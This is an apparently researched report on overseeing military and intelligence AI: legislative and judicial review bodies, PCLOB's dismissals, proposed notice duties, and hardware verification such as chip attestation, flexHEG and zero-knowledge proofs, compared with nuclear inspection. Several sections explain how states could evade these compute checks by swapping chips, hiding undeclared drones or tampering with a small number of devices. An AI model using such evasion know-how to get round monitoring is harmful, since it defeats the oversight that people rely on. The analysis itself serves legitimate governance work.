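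Independent oversight bodies have published few reviews of AI so far. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security wrote a classified report on how two intelligence agencies assess, approve and deploy AI, then released an unclassified summary. *Public report Part 2 Review report of the agencies use of AI*, the summary, notes that the country's intelligence law does not expressly address AI. It leaves out technical capabilities and operations, so readers learn how the agencies govern their systems but cannot judge any particular use. Canada's equivalent, NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), was still in progress in December 2025.

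In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's technology panel has published a framework for assessing AI, but it contains no findings about any agency. The commissioner's office is interested in AI only when public authorities use it with investigatory powers, such as interception (IPCO, 2025). A British model that ranked targets from drone footage would probably fall outside that limit.

### Committees that may not examine current operations

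The laws that give parliamentary committees access to secrets also often keep current operations from them. Malik, Nayak and colleagues found this in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (October 2026). They compared six democracies by asking whether each committee could lawfully receive a report on an autonomous cyber operation that was about to begin or already running.

| Country | What stands in the way |
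|---|---|
| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
| United Kingdom | The committee and the prime minister must normally agree that the operation is over |
| France | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions for them |
| Germany | The committee oversees three intelligence agencies, but not the armed forces' cyber units |
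| India | The defence committee has no legal right to classified briefings |
| United States | The intelligence committees receive notice of covert action, but military operations follow other rules |

By this count, only the American intelligence committees could receive such a report, and only for covert action. Malik and colleagues think legislators agreed not to second-guess operations in progress in exchange for access to secrets.

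The study's scores rest on its authors' own reading of the statutes. They had three copies of a language model repeat the scoring, and in all three sets of scores only one of the six could clearly receive the report. But the copies matched the authors' scores exactly in only 53 percent of cells, and copies of one model may make the same mistakes. The study also overlooks an American law that requires written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. It counts only quarterly briefings, which makes the American gap look wider than it is.

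The study covers committees of politicians, so the bargain need not apply to other kinds of oversight body. British judges and the Dutch TIB read plans for secret surveillance before it starts, and both can refuse permission.

### A 72-hour notice, tested on Stuxnet

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a cleared oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber operations. The duty would cover offensive systems that can act without a person approving each engagement and that could affect civilian infrastructure. In the notice, the government would confirm that officials had established who was deploying and commanding the system, and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, but leave out the underlying evidence.

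A written notice is easy to fill with standard phrases. The committee could therefore question, in private, the technical staff who reviewed the operation. Several people would find it harder to keep a false story consistent than to sign a false form. This is plausible, but it appears not to have been tested directly among bodies that handle secrets.

The proposal's rule for current operations is based on Canada's. A Canadian minister can block a committee of parliamentarians from reviewing an operation while it is running, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation ends. Under the proposal, the minister could delay the committee's review but not the notice.

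Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, became public in 2010. The study attributes it to the United States and Israel, and reports that no congressional committee received a briefing before its deployment. Under the scheme, a committee would have received a description of the intended target within three days of authorisation. When the malware spread to thousands of computers elsewhere, the committee could have checked whether officials had foreseen this.

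The government would still have had ways to avoid scrutiny. Stuxnet had to act alone inside a plant cut off from the internet, but the study calls it a "human-supervised deployment", so officials might have argued that the duty did not apply. They could also have delayed the review for the several years the campaign ran. Stuxnet's makers released at least three versions in 2009 and 2010, and the proposal does not specify whether a new version needs a new notice. The scheme would probably have preserved evidence outside the executive without preventing any damage.

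It would not cover Maven, because Maven is not a cyber weapon and officers approve its targets. A version for targeting software would need a different trigger, such as the first authorisation to use a model for a new task.

### A board outside both companies and governments

Some reformers want overseers with no ties to the state. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, published in March 2026, calls for a "third way" of independent boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. Its author distrusts companies because they can rewrite their own promises, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. The author also distrusts governments, which can punish a company for political reasons, and cites the Pentagon's action against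 Anthropic as a possible example.

The author helped found Meta's Oversight Board and offers it as an imperfect model. The board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta chose many of the first members, but the 21-member board now recruits its own. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its broader recommendations. In one ruling, the board overturned Meta's removal of a video by Taiwanese authorities warning about scams. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for the board, so the author suggests a fund supported by the whole industry.

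Meta's Oversight Board can look at a disputed post, and Meta can restore it, but a similar board for military AI on a classified network could not read the prompts without security clearances. Its rulings would also bind a supplier that, like Anthropic, might be unable to enforce them. If members got clearances, the government would decide who could serve and what they could publish, so the board would no longer be independent of it.

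A board without security clearances could still do useful work on public promises. It could compare successive versions of a company's policy, press for the release of contract clauses, and hear employees' complaints about unclassified matters. But it could not find out whether officers at the command in the example had checked a second source.

### Dismissal, capture and overload

An executive can quickly disable an oversight body, as happened to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a five-seat board that needs three members to conduct official business. In May a federal judge ruled that the removal of two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, was unlawful. He wrote that members whom the president could fire freely would be "beholden to the very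 authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling in July. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, a business regulator, from dismissal at will. The PCLOB case was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

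PCLOB has an argument that the trade commission lacked, because it can only examine and advise. The Supreme Court relied on the commission's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases and sue, which it considers executive. But the law that created PCLOB does not expressly forbid the president from dismissing its members, so the board could lose on that ground alone.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists options still open to Congress, such as requiring a quorum, a minimum number of members, before an agency can act. A quorum requirement may restrain a president who wants to use a regulator, but it also lets a president who dislikes a watchdog's scrutiny end it by firing enough members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board dropped to a single member in 2017 and could not conduct business until it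 had new ones, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

The board tried to fix this in October 2024 with a policy that lets its staff keep working when it has too few members. Williams defended the policy in 2025, saying the board could still release staff reports as long as one member remained. In April 2026 the board published a staff report that praised Section 702 surveillance and warned that too few searches for Americans' data could cause the FBI to miss threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that a critic called it a "BethCLOB report".

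The staff may be right about the searches. But when the full board reported on Section 702 in 2023, it split three to two, with Williams in the minority, and readers could compare the two sides. The policy kept reports coming, but they lacked this kind of disagreement.

Congress could instead put the new body in the legislative branch, like the GAO, where the president could not dismiss its members. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official it can remove. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the body secure tenure and giving it a binding power to stop the military. Secure tenure is probably worth more, because members who have it can still report a breach to Congress, and without it they might be dismissed before they could use a binding power.

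Capture, in which overseers come to see things as the agency does, is harder to spot. Overseers depend on the agency for information, and people who understand its systems have often worked there. The British commissioner's six-member technology panel includes academics and former spies, according to Computer Weekly. This mix is a sensible remedy, since former insiders know where to look and academics have less loyalty to people at the agency. Funding is another weak point in Britain, because the Home Office funds the commissioner, and the home secretary signs many of the warrants that the commissioner's judges check.

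These ties do not appear to have silenced the commissioner. In 2019 the previous commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled intercepted data unlawfully. However, MI5 had known about the problem for years before telling him, and in the meantime his judges had approved warrants relying on its assurances, much as the American surveillance court did in the phone-records case.

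Too much work can weaken an oversight body even when nobody intends to weaken it. The judges under Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversee more than 600 public authorities, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). Britain gave routine requests for phone and internet records to a separate group of officials, which left the judges more time for the most intrusive powers. The commissioner also investigates serious errors. In 2023 his inspectors looked into 11 possible cases, and he decided that the people affected should be told in two of them, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*.

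A military AI oversight body would struggle to approve every target. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the Iran campaign. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 170 hours a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers. A country could afford that many, but a target that moves after 10 minutes would be gone before the review ended.

### Would outside review slow commanders down?

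Commanders object that an outsider who can intervene in an operation will cause delays and perhaps deaths. Officers who expect outsiders to review their decisions may also become too cautious, or spend time during battle writing memos to protect themselves. The Dutch intelligence services similarly argued that prior approval was too slow for cyber operations, in which a hostile hacker can switch servers within hours.

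The Dutch parliament responded by moving some checks to a later stage. Since July 2024, the intelligence services have needed less advance approval to investigate countries with offensive cyber programmes, so they can act faster. The CTIVD, which oversees the services, can examine these operations as they run and issue a binding order to stop them.

A military oversight body could avoid interfering in combat by examining target files only after an operation ends, then deciding whether to suspend the command's use of the model. This would come too late for anyone already killed, but it could prevent the same failure in the next operation. British law already forbids the commissioner from unduly impeding the armed forces' operational effectiveness when he reviews past conduct.

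Officers have reason to fear being judged in hindsight, since a reviewer who knows that a building was a school may struggle to imagine not knowing. The law of war already judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a reviewer could apply the same standard. Good logs would then help a careful officer by showing what was on the screen when the officer decided.

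Some operations have no clear end, so it is hard to set a date for the review. The US campaign against al-Qaeda began in 2001, and a government could describe almost any strike since then as part of it. A minister who wants to delay a review should have to renew the delay every few months and give the oversight body written reasons each time.

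## Can technology prove that a limit is kept without revealing secrets?

An oversight body has to read secret files, and anyone who reads them could leak them. Cryptographers and chip designers have developed tools that can confirm a fact about a computer without revealing the data on it. These tools can show which software ran on a particular chip, but not why someone ran it.

### Four tools

A cryptographic commitment uses the same kind of hash that protects an audit log. A military calculates a file's hash, which works as a fingerprint, then publishes the hash and keeps the file secret. Years later, the military can show the file to an inspector, who recalculates the hash to check that the file is unchanged.

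Short files need extra protection. Suppose a file contains only the distance from a hospital at which targeting software stops recommending strikes. An enemy could hash every distance from 1 to 1,000 metres and see which one matches. The military can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip and publishes a matching public key. When the chip starts, a small fixed program calculates the hash of the software about to run, and the chip signs it. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the secret key. An inspector also sends a new random number for the chip to include in the signed statement, so that nobody can reuse an old signature.

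A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. Their owner wants to prove that the colours differ without revealing which ball is red. The inspector puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks the owner whether she swapped them. A bluffing owner would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

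A military could similarly prove that a model with a known fingerprint produced a particular answer, without handing over the model. For large language models, producing such a proof has taken far more computation than running the model, so the method is better suited to occasional checks than to checking every request.

Tamper-resistant hardware can protect these checks and also enforce rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, describes an ambitious design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could read everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key, and the chip could no longer sign anything. The second processor could either report on the chip's work or block work that broke a rule.

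### One check from start to finish

Heron, the invented targeting system, has a rule that an officer must check a second source. A short program called the rule file keeps the "approve" button locked until the officer opens that source.

1. In January, a cleared inspector reads and tests the rule file. The military gives the oversight body the fingerprints of the rule file and the model.
2. Each day, the oversight body sends Heron's chip a new random number. The chip restarts and returns a signed message containing that number and the fingerprints of the two files it has loaded.
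3. In December, the inspector compares the signed fingerprints with those from January.

The messages contain no targets, prompts or informants' names. They are also short enough for a person to carry out of a classified facility, so the network can stay disconnected from the internet. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a similar arrangement for military data centres, in which only minimal statements of compliance would leave the building.

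If the fingerprints match, the inspector knows that a chip with this key loaded exactly these two files on those days, provided nobody stole the key or corrupted the start-up program. The check would reveal a secret change to the limit, such as requiring one officer's approval instead of two, even though the public never read either version. A supplier such as OpenAI could use the same method to confirm that its classifiers were still loaded beside its model.

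| Question | Does a match answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did this chip load the approved model and rule file? | Yes, if the chip's security held |
| Is the rule a good one? | No, someone has to read and test it |
| Did the officer read the second source? | No, only that the software required the officer to open it |
| What did the military do with Heron's recommendations? | No |
| Did another machine run different software? | No |

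A more detailed record could connect a particular strike to a particular recommendation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates in which a chip confirms that a specific model produced a specific output from a specific input. A limited open-source version already exists. It is harder to ensure that an operator cannot delete a certificate or run the model without creating one.

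Even a complete set of certificates would not show the user's purpose. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a chip that searches software for security flaws cannot detect whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. Certificates also would not have exposed the search for the Ohio student's phone number.

### How much of this exists?

Baker and colleagues identify six layers, or ways to check how a state uses AI chips. The layers would provide largely independent evidence, so if a state evaded one, another might still reveal the cheating.

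| Layer | How it would work | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Well-tested open designs, adopted by the leading chipmakers |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Suitable devices, and software that can spot undeclared work |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and other sensors show whether chips did more work than declared | Better estimates of the power each task should use, and tamper-proof enclosures |
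| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches | No new technology, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | No new technology, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal breaches | No new technology, but other countries may be unable to verify the findings |

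Baker and colleagues conclude that the three technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Chips are a particular weakness. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

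Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who share machines, but it is weaker than attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey published in April 2026, finds that the gap between the two "remains substantial but is narrowing". The commercial standard would not be enough for a limit on military AI, because the body under inspection would be part of a state and would have the chips in its own buildings.

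To avoid relying on the chips, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would supply raw evidence of what the chips had done, but someone would still have to check it against the rules.

Another option is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most technical methods needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often replace them. They thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Verification proposals still rely heavily on inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight and lists on-site inspectors in seven, but checks built into chips in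 only four.

Most of this research concerns the development or large-scale use of the most advanced models, which takes thousands of chips for months. A targeting system could run on far fewer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks. They think chip features and network taps might detect small uses of advanced models, but doubt that sensors and staff reports would do so reliably.

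Sampling is also less likely to catch small violations. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart or closely testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state had tampered with 1,000 of them, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. If it had tampered with only 10, the chance would be about 1 percent. Ten chips could not train a leading model in secret, but they might be enough to run a targeting model without its rule file.

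### Why drones are harder

A drone's chip could in principle refuse to release a weapon without a signed approval from an operator. Aarne and Petrie consider this kind of guarantee for military drones but call the idea "still quite speculative". They do not know how to turn arms-control commitments into rules that a chip can check. For instance, a requirement for "appropriate" human judgment would have to become something like a rule that a named officer must have signed within the previous 10 minutes.

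Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult problem" to stop a military from replacing the restricted chip with an ordinary one when war breaks out. A self-destructing enclosure does not solve it, because a mechanic can throw the whole enclosure away. Designers could make the rest of the drone depend on the original chip, but another state would then want to inspect the connections, and the drone's owner would not want to reveal them. Soldiers would also have reason to fear that a faulty chip might block a lawful shot.

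The chip would have little information about its surroundings. According to Aarne and Petrie, a chip would have difficulty detecting even that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. They still see some value in chips that only report. Two states that both wanted reassurance could exchange reports in peacetime, and each could stop if the other did. That might reduce the risk of an accidental clash, but the reports could stop as soon as a war began.

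### What happened with nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. They want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but the owner cannot let them learn its design. An information barrier is a sealed device that measures the radiation from the container and compares it with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. It shows the inspectors only a green light if the object passes or a red light if it fails.

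The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty included a simpler measurement. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Full information barriers have been demonstrated, but no arms-control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is genuine. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to inspect material from dismantled weapons. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian specialists a system that measured a classified plutonium component and displayed only whether it had passed. Russian scientists demonstrated their own system in 2009, and Britain and Norway built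 a prototype together. In 2016, a team led from Princeton tested a zero-knowledge method on metal cubes rather than warheads.

Politics explains much of this, since no treaty in force required such a check. But engineers also had trouble building a device that both sides could trust. The owner worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch makes it show a false pass. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose one at random to take apart. But an AI chip with billions of transistors is much harder to examine than a radiation detector. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, with the device locking if the processors' outputs didn't match, but both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

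Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that plutonium emits neutrons whether or not its owner cooperates. A forbidden copy of an AI model emits nothing distinctive. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent to these physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. Nuclear arms control is itself in trouble, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

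### When the two sides are rivals

Within one country, a legislature can give an inspector access to the files. The United States and China have no inspector whom both would obey, so they have relied on statements.

When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no verification measures, and neither country can inspect the other's launch software. Both governments have a strong reason to keep this limit, since neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war. That makes the promise more believable, but it does not show whether AI shapes the warnings and options a leader would use to decide.

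In September 2026 China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

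The understanding between Trump and Xi goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but keeping humans "involved" is a weaker requirement than keeping them in "control", since an officer who approves a list of 300 targets in one click is still involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An incident channel could help the two militaries discuss a drone that had strayed, but each would still be relying on the other's description of its own software.

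The United Nations talks involve many more countries and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and has no inspectorate. In a statement published by the United Nations, the chair of the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons told a preparatory committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Software like Maven, which leaves the decision to an officer, would probably fall outside that description.

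On 21 November the treaty's 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, because decisions require consensus and powers including the United States and Russia objected. Instead, they gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia considered existing law sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

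Even with a binding treaty, states would still have to work out how to check each other. Until they do, a state can try to make its promises more believable through its own actions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use much more powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could send a costly signal, which is an action that a state would avoid if it planned to break its word, because it would lose too much. A public promise is one example, because breaking it damages a government's reputation. The United States could also offer a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the feared action difficult or impossible.

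Both become harder if AI changes the balance of power. A government may sincerely make a promise when it has little to gain from breaking it, then later find that it has an enormous amount to gain. A new president may also have different intentions. Patell and Guest add that American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if rivals are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. It is more feasible if rivals are unsure, because a modest increase in their confidence could then be enough to prevent a war.

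A state would gain less by breaking a promise of human control over drones, so a smaller penalty might be enough to make the promise believable. The state could publish a fingerprint of its drones' control software. A rival that later recovered the software from a wreck could check whether it matched. A mismatch would embarrass the state, though it could blame a routine update unless it had promised to publish a new fingerprint for each version.

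### Are limits on software unverifiable in principle?

Sceptics argue that no inspection can prove that a military is keeping a limit that exists only in software. A drone that waits for an operator's permission and one that does not may differ by a single line of code. An inspector who sees the permission step one day cannot tell whether it will still be there the next. A missile strike also looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, seems to support the sceptics because it shows that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave.

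The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can write a particular program so that others can check it. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, has a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. Nobody can produce a comparable proof that a large neural network will always tell a tank from a bus. But a small program outside the network could enforce human control by blocking the weapon unless the program received a valid approval. People could prove that this program worked even if they didn't understand how the network recognises tanks.

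Inspectors can also check what happened in each strike, instead of trying to prove that a weapon cannot act alone. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed this in 2013. A state would keep a sealed record of each engagement, including the operator's decision, and give its hash to a treaty organisation. If a strike looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for that one record and check it against the hash. A state could still invent an approval before calculating the hash, but it would have to do so quickly and keep the story consistent with its other records and the accounts of the people on duty.

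Several weak checks can add up, although the sceptics are right that no single one is conclusive. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the six layers had a 30 percent chance of detecting a breach. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 88 percent. If one hidden flaw made the three technical layers succeed or fail together, they would count as one, and the chance would fall to 76 percent. Even that could deter a government that cared about its reputation.

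Undeclared machines remain the hardest problem. A state could let inspectors check every drone at one base and keep a few hundred others, with different software, in a warehouse. Inspectors looking for a secret data centre can trace its chips and its electricity supply. A warehouse of drones uses little power and looks like any other warehouse, so inspectors would probably need a tip from a spy or someone who works there.
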